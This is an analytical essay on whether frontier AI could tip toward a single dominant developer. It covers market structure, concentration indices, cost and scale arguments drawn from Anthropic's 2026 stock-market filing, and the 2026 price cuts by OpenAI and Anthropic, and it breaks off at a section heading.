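# Market concentration in frontier AI: below-cost pricing, lock-in and the chance of a single dominant developer

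## How the market for frontier AI works and what would count as monopoly

Frontier AI is the business of building and selling the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text and other data, and they can answer questions, write computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In December 2026, three American companies lead the field: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. They are followed by Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon, the French company Mistral and several Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Many of these followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

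It is unclear whether competition among these companies will last, and the outcome would affect more than prices. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that if AI came to do most cognitive work, the market for models would cover nearly the whole economy, and whoever controlled that market would also gain political and social power.

### What developers sell and what they depend on

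Developers sell the same models in several forms. Businesses mostly buy metered access. Their software sends requests to the developer's computers, and the developer bills by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. People who use an assistant such as ChatGPT can get a basic version free or pay a flat monthly subscription for a better one. Most use the free version. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026 and over 50 million subscribers, according to a July 2026 opinion of the French competition authority reported by PPC Land, a trade publication. Advertising may cover part of the cost of serving free users. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026. Anthropic announced a month later that Claude would not carry any.

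Models sit in the middle of a supply chain, and concentration varies widely along it. The figures below come from the OECD's July 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*.

| Layer | What sellers supply | Examples | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia; Google, for its own use and its cloud | Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023 |
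| Cloud | Rented computing power in data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The three largest companies had 74 percent in 2023 |
| Models | Access to trained models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 47 developers of language models in April 2026, against 9 in January 2024 |
| Applications | Products built on models | Cursor for programming, Harvey for legal work | Many sellers, with a risk of lock-in and of default placement |

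Most of the 47 model developers are far from the frontier. The OECD's economists also count the developers whose models offer the best quality available at some price, and that number rose from two to eight over three years. A developer tends to stay on this price-quality frontier for only months. Developers therefore face real competition for customers, but they buy chips and computing power from very few suppliers.

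Some companies work in several layers at once. Google designs chips, rents out data centres, trains Gemini and builds it into Android phones. Such a company can favour its own products or bundle them, which the OECD regards as a threat to competition even while model prices fall. According to the French authority, it has become easy to start an AI agent (an assistant that plans and carries out tasks of several steps) because a newcomer can rent or download somebody else's model, but it is hard to grow one because established platforms already have the users and the data, and running costs rise with every request.

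### Why size might feed on itself

A fixed cost does not rise with the number of customers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Google bears that cost whether the model has a thousand users or a billion; spread over one million users it comes to $130 each, and over 100 million to $1.30. Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit of use. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens written by its GPT-4o model, a price that Korinek and Vipra took to be close to what running the model cost. If F is the fixed cost, c the marginal cost and q the amount of use, then

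average cost = F/q + c

and the first term shrinks as q grows. These are economies of scale. Whether they are strong enough to produce a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, depends on costs far larger than those of 2023.

A switching cost is the money, work or lost convenience of changing supplier. A law firm that has spent months checking how Claude handles its contracts would have to repeat much of that work to switch to Gemini. A network effect arises when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a messaging service does when friends join. AI differs from the platforms of the 2000s because, as Korinek and Vipra observe, a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else signs up. A data feedback loop is a similar but weaker effect, in which data from a product's use improve it and the improvement attracts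 more use. But user data are not the main source of better models, and the economist Joshua Gans, whom Korinek and Vipra cite, showed that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

Market tipping is a shift from several competing firms to one dominant firm, driven by advantages that grow with size. Online search and social media are the usual examples. Korinek and Vipra write that digital platforms typically attracted many entrants, which lost heavily for years until a shake-out left one or a few that could raise prices. Large fixed costs and users' reluctance to switch push AI toward the same outcome, while weak network effects make it less likely. A good AI model can also help its maker build the next one faster, an advantage that platforms lacked.

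### Measuring concentration

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. Squaring gives one large firm much more weight than several small ones with the same total share. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3.

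Under the US merger guidelines of December 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Five equal firms would give an index of 2,000, and six would give about 1,667. At the start of the second Trump administration, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jointly decided to keep the guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post. The agencies use them to screen mergers, and presume harm to competition if a merger in a highly concentrated market would raise the index by more than 100 points. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, their shares of 20 and 10 percent would become a single share of 30 percent, and the index would rise by 400 points to 3,400. The agencies do not presume harm from a high index alone.

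The index can be calculated only after the market has been defined. For consumer assistants, *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？*, by the Chinese commentator 防冷涂的腊 (2026), gives shares of worldwide traffic to chatbot websites in May 2026 of 52.7 percent for ChatGPT, 27.3 percent for Gemini and 8.9 percent for Claude. Those three shares contribute about 3,602 points to the index. The remaining 11.1 percent can add at most 84, since no other seller is larger than Claude. A year earlier, when ChatGPT had 76.4 percent, the index was 5,900 or more. The market was therefore highly concentrated on both dates, but concentration fell rapidly over the year.

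Counting monthly users instead of visits lowers ChatGPT's share to 46.4 percent at the end of May, according to The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). That share alone contributes 2,153 points, so the conclusion for assistants is the same under either measure.

Business access is harder to measure, because companies resell one another's models. In an estimate of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, which Korinek and Vipra reproduce, OpenAI had 39 percent and Microsoft 30 percent, although Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Counted as rivals, the two add 2,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If spending is instead assigned to the developer of the underlying model, OpenAI's share is 69 percent, which adds 4,761 points. Coding tools are a further complication, because a company can buy models from its competitors. Cursor,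 whose annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by November 2025 according to 防冷涂的腊, sells coding tools and buys models from developers that also sell coding tools.

The widest market would include every model, even open-weight ones. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, puts frontier models at 53 percent of tokens in August 2026 and in the mid-40s by early October. Three developers that split 45 percent equally would add only 675 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. This probably understates concentration, because the leading developers also sell cheaper models and because token counts ignore the usually higher price of frontier tokens. Shares of revenue would overstate concentration, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays the developer nothing, so its use isn't counted.

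US courts define a market by asking which products buyers treat as reasonable substitutes. In the case over du Pont's cellophane, du Pont made over 70 percent of American cellophane, but cellophane was less than 20 percent of flexible packaging. The Supreme Court chose flexible packaging as the market and ruled that du Pont had no monopoly. Critics replied that du Pont had already raised its price to the monopoly level, and that almost anything looks like a substitute at a high enough price. In AI the error could run the other way. If the current price is below cost, customers may accept a small increase that they would refuse from a higher starting point, which would make the market seem narrower than it is.

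### A large share, power over prices, and unlawful monopoly

A firm's market share describes its sales at one moment, and a firm can have a large share without having market power or monopoly power. The Supreme Court defines market power as the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow. Monopoly power is a stronger and more lasting form of it, "the power to control prices or exclude competition". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report withdrawn in 2009 but still useful as a collection of case law, gives the example of a big firm surrounded by small rivals selling the same thing. If the rivals can quickly expand when the big firm raises its price, the increase fails. An open-weight model that any cloud company can host might limit a large developer's prices in the same way, provided that customers think the model is good enough.

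The evidence up to spring 2026 suggests that sellers in the model layer lack durable power over prices. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers' bills may not have fallen with it, since agents use many more tokens per task, but higher usage doesn't show that sellers have the power to charge more. They could still gain that power later, after some rivals have left the market.

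Unlawful monopolisation is narrower again. The FTC explains that under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, a company may have a monopoly and charge high prices, but it breaks the law if it gains or keeps its position by unreasonable methods. The Congressional Research Service (2005) likewise says that "no fault" monopolisation does not exist in American law. Courts start from market share. Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alcoa* that 90 percent is enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent is doubtful and 33 percent is certainly too little. In 2008 the Justice Department knew of no court that had found monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market. ChatGPT's consumer share in May 2026 was therefore close to the lowest at which a case has been practicable, and it was falling. Separate legal tests determine whether pricing below cost counts as an unreasonable method.

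In its July 2026 opinion, the French authority put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in AI agents at over 84 percent and warned of lock-in, but it did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

### One dominant developer, or models sold near cost

Some expect a single developer to reach far more capable AI before the rest and gather enormous wealth and power, a scenario the technology publisher O'Reilly describes as a winner-takes-all race. Others expect models to become a commodity. Tunguz recalls the comparison with airlines, which have high costs, thin margins and services that passengers can hardly tell apart.

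If the second expectation holds, sellers may be unable to cover their fixed costs. When products are interchangeable, each seller has reason to undercut the others until the price p falls to the marginal cost c. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought prices in 2024 were close to it. A seller with fixed costs F that sells q units makes a profit of (p − c)q − F, so at p = c it loses all of F, however much it sells. Either fixed costs come down, another line of business pays for them, or some sellers leave. Commodity pricing may therefore lead to concentration.

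*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, December 2026) sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable models will become and how much capital a competitive model will require.

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models interchangeable** | Generic AI: many companies reach the frontier, models are cheap, and value moves to applications and distribution | Brent Crude AI: models are alike, as barrels of oil are, but only very large companies can produce them |
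| **Models not interchangeable** | Specialized Frontiers: general models are much alike, while lasting leads arise in fields with private data | Big AI: each generation needs more computing power, data and money, and a few giants keep the frontier to themselves |

Gahntz reckons that only Big AI would justify the valuations investors have put on the frontier developers, and that suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. But even Big AI is an oligopoly, and a single developer would dominate only if something else pulled it ahead of the other giants. Of the four scenarios, Brent Crude AI is closest to the outcome described in Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), where differences between models shrink and several companies survive, as in cloud computing, as long as they can keep up massive investment.

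The 2026 evidence on capital leans toward the right-hand column. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, though not all of that money goes into models. The main reason to doubt this reading is the availability of cheap Chinese models. The evidence is much less clear on how interchangeable the best models are, and most of the dispute between Brent Crude AI and Big AI depends on this.

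Ten developments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, bear on these questions. Anthropic's stock-market filing is the best available evidence on fixed and marginal costs because it made a frontier developer's accounts public. The price cuts that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 help show whether competition between sellers of similar models pushes prices down to cost or below it. Flat-rate subscriptions and free plans raise the question of who can afford to lose money for longest. Switching costs are easiest to observe among business customers, many of whom have changed supplier since 2023. Lock-in seems most likely with personal assistants, which store memories and have default places on phones.

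Chinese open-weight models are the most obvious rivals that could stop a leader from raising its prices. AI that speeds up AI research is the most likely way for one developer to get too far ahead for the others to catch up. If investors lose patience, dependence on cloud companies may determine which developers survive. Government export controls on chips and restrictions on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may shield leading American developers from foreign competition. The developers' lobbying, which includes a request for an exemption from antitrust law, could also change the rules for judging a monopoly.

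## What Anthropic's stock-market filing shows about costs and scale

The cost argument for expecting one dominant developer rests on the claims that building a frontier model is very expensive and that serving one more customer is cheap. For years outsiders had to estimate both costs because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published accounts. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before first selling shares to the public, includes the company's accounts. Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2.

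### The natural-monopoly argument

Korinek and Vipra, whose analysis appeared in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025, trace the industry's tendency to concentrate to these economies of scale: a developer pays for computing power, data and scarce researchers before its first sale, and the finished model then serves many purposes. (They also expect AI that helps to build its successor to favour a leader, but that mechanism doesn't depend on average cost.)

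In a 2024 RAND study, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk turned the argument into a set of criteria. They looked for economies of scale, economies of scope and cost subadditivity, and compared the rising cost of training with the growth of the market.

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make two products more cheaply than two specialised firms could. If x is the amount of coding help and y the amount of legal help, the condition is

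C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y)

where C is total cost. General-purpose models fit this well, since a single training run serves programmers and lawyers alike.

Subadditivity is the formal definition of a natural monopoly. A cost function is subadditive at a total output Q if

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms. Suppose that each firm has a fixed cost F and a constant serving cost c per unit. Then n firms together spend nF + cQ, while a single firm spends F + cQ. The single firm is cheaper by (n − 1)F, and this is true however large the market becomes. Taken strictly, any industry with such costs is a natural monopoly for ever, even one in which F is trivial next to sales. What matters in practice is how much the duplicated fixed cost adds to each unit, and whether customers pay enough to cover it.

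Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion to develop and $0.15 per unit to serve, in a market of 20 billion units. If one firm serves the whole market, its average cost per unit is 10/20 + 0.15 = $0.65. If two firms each develop such a model and split the market equally, the average cost rises to 10/10 + 0.15 = $1.15.

| Hypothetical case | Fixed cost per firm | Market, in units | Average cost, one firm | Average cost, two equal firms |
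|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 billion | 20 billion | $0.65 | $1.15 |
| Market doubles | $10 billion | 40 billion | $0.40 | $0.65 |
| Market doubles, fixed cost rises 2.5 times | $25 billion | 40 billion | $0.78 | $1.40 |

If customers will pay $0.80 a unit, the starting market can support one firm but not two. After the market doubles, two firms can both make money. When the fixed cost grows faster than the market, there is room for only one again. In general, the number of equal firms that can break even at a price p is at most

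n = (p − c)Q / F

which is the market's whole margin over serving cost divided by the fixed cost of one firm. The three cases give 1.3, 2.6 and 1.04.

The formula assumes a fixed price, but competition would lower it. In the doubled market, a monopolist would have costs of $0.40 but could keep charging $0.80. Two competing firms might charge customers less, even though they would waste $10 billion on duplicate development.

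F depends on how much developers choose to spend on research, and they spend more when there is more to win. The economist John Sutton called such spending endogenous sunk costs, and he showed that when firms compete by spending on quality, a larger market does not necessarily support more firms. The third row of the table is therefore a serious possibility. Whether it describes frontier AI depends on how fast developers' fixed costs are rising compared with their sales.

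### Anthropic's revenue and operating results

Anthropic's sales were $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. This was earlier than planned, as Anthropic had reportedly told investors not to expect a profitable full year before 2028, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. In the third quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to the amended filing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Auditors have checked the annual figures but not those for 2026.

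Anthropic's largest expense is what it calls compute and infrastructure, meaning the chips, data centres and running time used to train models and serve customers. This expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The remaining rows of the table below were calculated by subtraction and division.

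| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating cost per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.92 | $1.03 |

Operating cost per dollar of revenue is only a rough measure of average cost, since a price cut raises the ratio even if each unit costs the same to produce. Anthropic's ratio fell from about $2.84 in the first half of 2025 to $0.92 within a year. Sales grew about fourteenfold while costs grew about fivefold, as economies of scale would predict.

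The third quarter interrupted the trend. One of the two reasons Anthropic gave was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations, which is unrelated to producing AI. Without that charge, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The other reason is that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute expense for the quarter, on capacity rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. The formula for average cost assumes that c stays the same however much a firm sells. But *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic normally contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a company that outgrows its plans has to pay more for capacity or turn customers away. A leader that suddenly won most of its rivals' business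 would face the same problem on a larger scale. This limit is probably temporary, since cheaper long contracts can replace the short ones, but it slows any tipping of the market while chips are scarce.

Anthropic's net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a poor guide to its scale. Strauss and O'Reilly attribute $94.3 billion of it to convertible notes and similar contracts, which entitle investors to shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed became worth more, and it had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, although no cash left the company.

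Anthropic's "adjusted" operating margin, by contrast, overstates profitability because it leaves out pay in the form of shares. The adjusted margin was 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Share-based pay was $2.2 billion in the first half for a staff of about 5,300, an average of more than $400,000 each in six months. The adjusted figures therefore understate one of the main fixed costs in Korinek and Vipra's account, the pay of scarce researchers.

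### Separating the cost of serving from the cost of research

The natural-monopoly argument depends on how Anthropic's costs divide between serving customers and developing models, and the published figures on this conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of revenue, meaning the direct cost of what the company sold, at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, and describes a further $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure for research and development.

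Those two sums add up to $12.1 billion, but EconoTimes gives only $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure in the same six months. Sacra reports $18.808 billion for nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which also leaves $8.945 billion for the first half. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the same two numbers. Research compute cannot be larger than all compute, so Kahn's description of the $9.7 billion must be wrong.

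The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's entire spending on research and development, including salaries and share awards. The rest of the accounts are consistent with this. Revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply total operating costs of $16.98 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for cost of revenue and $9.7 billion for research leaves $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else, a plausible amount for a company of this size. If nearly all of the cost of revenue is compute, about $6.5 billion of compute remains for research and any other use.

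On these figures, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same percentage. Kahn's growth rate of 135 percent implies that the cost of revenue a year earlier, in the first half of 2025, was about $1.0 billion against sales of $1.16 billion, so Anthropic then kept about 12 cents of each dollar.

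Such a jump could have several causes. Anthropic may have learned to run its models with much less computing power, or its customers may have moved to models with higher prices relative to their running costs. Readers of the accounts cannot separate these effects, because Anthropic does not disclose how many tokens it processed. Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to require disclosure of token volumes, along with revenue and cost per token. They point out that oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average prices and average production costs.

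It is also unclear how Anthropic accounts for the computing power used by the many people who use Claude without paying. A company can book this expense as cost of revenue, or as sales and marketing if it treats free use as a way of attracting customers. Neither the $2.4 billion nor the compute total shows which method Anthropic uses. If it books free use outside cost of revenue, the 85 percent covers only paying customers.

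If all $8.945 billion of compute spending had gone into serving users and none into training, Anthropic's margin would have been 45 percent. Anthropic did train models in those months, so its margin over the computing cost of serving all users, including free ones, was higher. Sacra rightly warns that the ratio of revenue to compute is not a gross margin, but it does give a lower bound on this margin.

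Fees to resellers could also lower the margin. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic is understood to record some of these sales gross. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20, a company that reports gross records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while one that reports net records $80 of revenue. A hypothetical fee of 20 percent on 40 percent of sales would lower the margin by eight percentage points, unless Anthropic already counts the fee in its cost of revenue.

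Even after allowing generously for all of this, customers in 2026 paid Anthropic well above what it cost to serve them. Korinek and Vipra's account of 2024, with prices close to running costs, still fits Anthropic's 12 percent margin in early 2025 but not its margin in early 2026. Apparently, enough customers thought Claude was different from the alternatives, at least for the work they needed, that Anthropic did not have to match the lowest price.

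Anthropic's compute costs will be harder to compare with those of later years. Until recently the company mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly describe a shift toward leasing equipment directly, which accountants treat more like an investment, with the cost spread over time. A change in the reported cost of compute may therefore reflect the form of the contract as well as the real cost of the machines.

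### Why an average margin cannot settle the price of one product

The 85 percent margin is an average over everything Anthropic sells, so the company's accounts don't show whether it sells any one model below cost. Suppose a company earns $90 from one model, which costs $3 to serve, and $10 from another, which costs $12 to serve. Its total revenue is $100 and its total serving cost is $15, so its average margin is 85 percent even though it sells the second model below cost.

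The reported figures imply that neither metered access nor subscriptions, each taken as a whole, sold for less than the serving cost that Anthropic booked. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, which leaves about $3.2 billion, mostly from subscriptions. Even if subscribers had caused all $2.4 billion of serving cost, that $3.2 billion would have exceeded it by $0.8 billion. This inference assumes that Anthropic booked all of its subscribers' use as cost of revenue. Anthropic may still lose money on a particular plan, a new model or its heaviest users.

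Research costs make the margin on a single product even harder to define. One training run supports every product, so there is no single correct way to divide its cost among them. Dividing research costs by revenue would assign about a fifth to subscriptions. Dividing them by computing use would assign half to subscriptions if subscribers used half of the computing power. A product could therefore look profitable under one rule and unprofitable under the other, with no change in what anybody paid or bought. More detailed accounts would not remove this ambiguity, because it follows from economies of scope.

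An average cost also differs from the cost of one more request, which matters most when a company decides whether to cut a price. If Anthropic has contracted machines standing idle, another request costs it little more than electricity, and perhaps not even that if the supplier charges a flat fee. Another request costs far more than average when the machines are full and Anthropic has to rent more at short notice. The company was evidently short of capacity in the third quarter. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that it does not report how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use, so outsiders cannot tell how long the shortage lasted or which products it affected.

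### How much a developer has to sell

Anthropic's first-half accounts allow a rough estimate of the sales a developer with its level of spending needs to break even. Costs other than the cost of revenue came to $14.6 billion. If each dollar of sales contributes 85 cents toward them, the developer needs 14.6/0.85, or about $17 billion, in revenue over six months. Had two companies with these same costs split Anthropic's sales equally, each would have lost about $7.6 billion. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of size, because the costs of sales staff and administration grow with the business.

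The sum required is also rising fast. Anthropic's operating costs were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

Until then, however, Anthropic's revenue had grown even faster. Compute spending outside the cost of revenue grew fivefold, from about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $6.5 billion a year later, again assuming that the cost of revenue is nearly all compute. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, which is closer to the second row of the hypothetical example than to the third. But between the second and third quarters of 2026, total compute costs grew faster than revenue, by 77 percent compared with 47 percent, according to Strauss and O'Reilly.

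One quarter is too short to establish a trend, particularly a quarter that included so much expensive short-term capacity. More importantly, Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't measure the growth of the whole market. Some of it came from new uses of AI and some presumably came from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, but Anthropic's accounts cannot show how much came from each. The second kind of growth spreads Anthropic's fixed costs over more sales and its rivals' fixed costs over fewer, and it makes no room for another firm.

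### OpenAI's reported finances and the case that rivals can coexist

OpenAI had not made a comparable public filing when Anthropic's appeared, but its audited accounts for 2025 had leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, relays the figures from Ed Zitron, whose reporting the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

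That is $2.60 of cost for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic, whose sales in 2025 were about a third of OpenAI's, spent $2.84 per dollar of revenue in the first half of that year. The comparison is inexact because the two companies record cloud sales differently, but OpenAI's much greater size had given it at most a small advantage on this measure. Within a year, Anthropic had cut its ratio to about $1.04 for a half-year and had briefly made an operating profit. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a private-investment data company, estimated that Anthropic had 37 cents of annualised revenue for every dollar of capital it had used, compared with 16 cents for OpenAI.

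These figures fit poorly with a simple natural-monopoly account, in which the firm with the largest sales has the lowest average cost and can undercut everyone else. OpenAI led in sales in 2025 and still lost more than it earned. Its average cost would have been far lower had it not chosen to spend so much on future models and free users. But leads last only months, so a leader that cut its research to lower its costs would soon have an inferior product.

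Several frontier AI developers have competed for years despite high fixed costs. The OECD's count of developers on the price-quality frontier increased while training spending rose sharply. Sacra reports more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app in August 2026, while Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model.

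Differences between products explain part of this. The hypothetical example assumes that customers care only about price, so the firm with the lowest average cost can take every sale. Sacra observes that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. Such customers value having two suppliers, and may pay enough extra to cover the duplicated fixed cost.

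Money from outside the model business explains much of the rest. Google can pay for Gemini out of its advertising profits. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, most of it raised from investors, and OpenAI's investors covered its losses in 2025. A firm with such backing can sell below average cost for a long time. The existence of several frontier developers in 2026 therefore shows that investors and parent companies were willing to finance them. It would show that the market itself can support several developers only if they covered all their costs, including research, from sales.

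No such group existed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic had made an operating profit in one quarter, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had returned to a loss. A developer driving out its rivals through lower average costs should be able to increase revenue faster than costs. In the quarter after its first profit, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its operating costs rose by $6.9 billion, or $4.9 billion without the donation charge.

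## The 2026 price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic: were they below cost?

In the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's costs exceeded its revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly cut their prices for metered access. OpenAI lowered the price of one model by 80 percent in a single day. If the cuts only passed on lower serving costs, rivals that make the same technical improvements can match them and stay in business. But if either company sold below cost, only rivals with equally generous investors or a profitable parent company can match the cuts, and the market may concentrate as the others leave.

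### The sequence of cuts

By spring, customers were complaining about their bills. Uber used up its 2026 token budget in four months, according to 许 in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the cost of using AI had become a huge problem. On June 11, *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was considering steep cuts to win business customers back from Anthropic. OpenAI expected Anthropic to lower its prices too and wanted to move first. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing that week.

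Both companies sell models in several sizes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, previewed on June 26, consisted of the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the small, cheap Luna. Anthropic charges most for Fable, less for Opus and less again for Sonnet. Customers pay one price for input, the text they send, and usually several times as much for output, the text the model writes. Cached input, text that the developer's machines have already processed and stored, costs much less. The table gives all three prices in dollars per million tokens, from Woolf's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

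| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | Launch price |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | Launch price |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | Introductory price |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | Launch price |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | Cut of 80 percent |
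| August 10 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | Introductory price becomes permanent |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | Promotion for three months |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | Cached input down from $1.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | New model |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | New model |
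| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | New model |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | New model |

The July 30 cut came only three weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, whereas developers often wait months to lower prices (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). OpenAI also cut Terra's prices by 20 percent that day, to $2 and $12, but left Sol's unchanged. Anthropic responded in August by cancelling a planned price increase for Sonnet 5, but it cut no prices. On September 22 the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its new prices were permanent. GPT-6 Sol now cost the same per token as Sonnet 5.

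Opus 5.5 still cost $4 and $20 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). Google was due to raise the introductory price of its Gemini 4 Argon to the same $4 and $20 on December 1, and to double the prices of two smaller models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, on January 1, 2027.

For agents, the price of cached input matters more than it may seem. An agent resends the whole history of its work at every step, and Woolf reckons that cached input makes up 96 to 99 percent of what coding agents consume. Suppose a task takes a million tokens, of which 970,000 are cached, 20,000 are fresh input and 10,000 are output. On GPT-5.6 Sol at launch, it cost

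0.97 × $0.50 + 0.02 × $5 + 0.01 × $30 = $0.89

and on GPT-6.1 Sol three months later about $0.24, a fall of 73 percent. The same task cost $0.84 on Opus 5 and $0.47 on Opus 5.5, a fall of 43 percent. Anthropic's own estimate for typical work, in *Claude Opus 5.5*, is 40 percent, although that also counts the newer model's use of fewer tokens. Woolf's claim that the September 1 change made Fable 70 to 75 percent cheaper for coding agents looks too high. In this example the saving is 44 percent, because output tokens are few but cost 50 times as much as cached ones did.

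### Savings, competition, investment or predation

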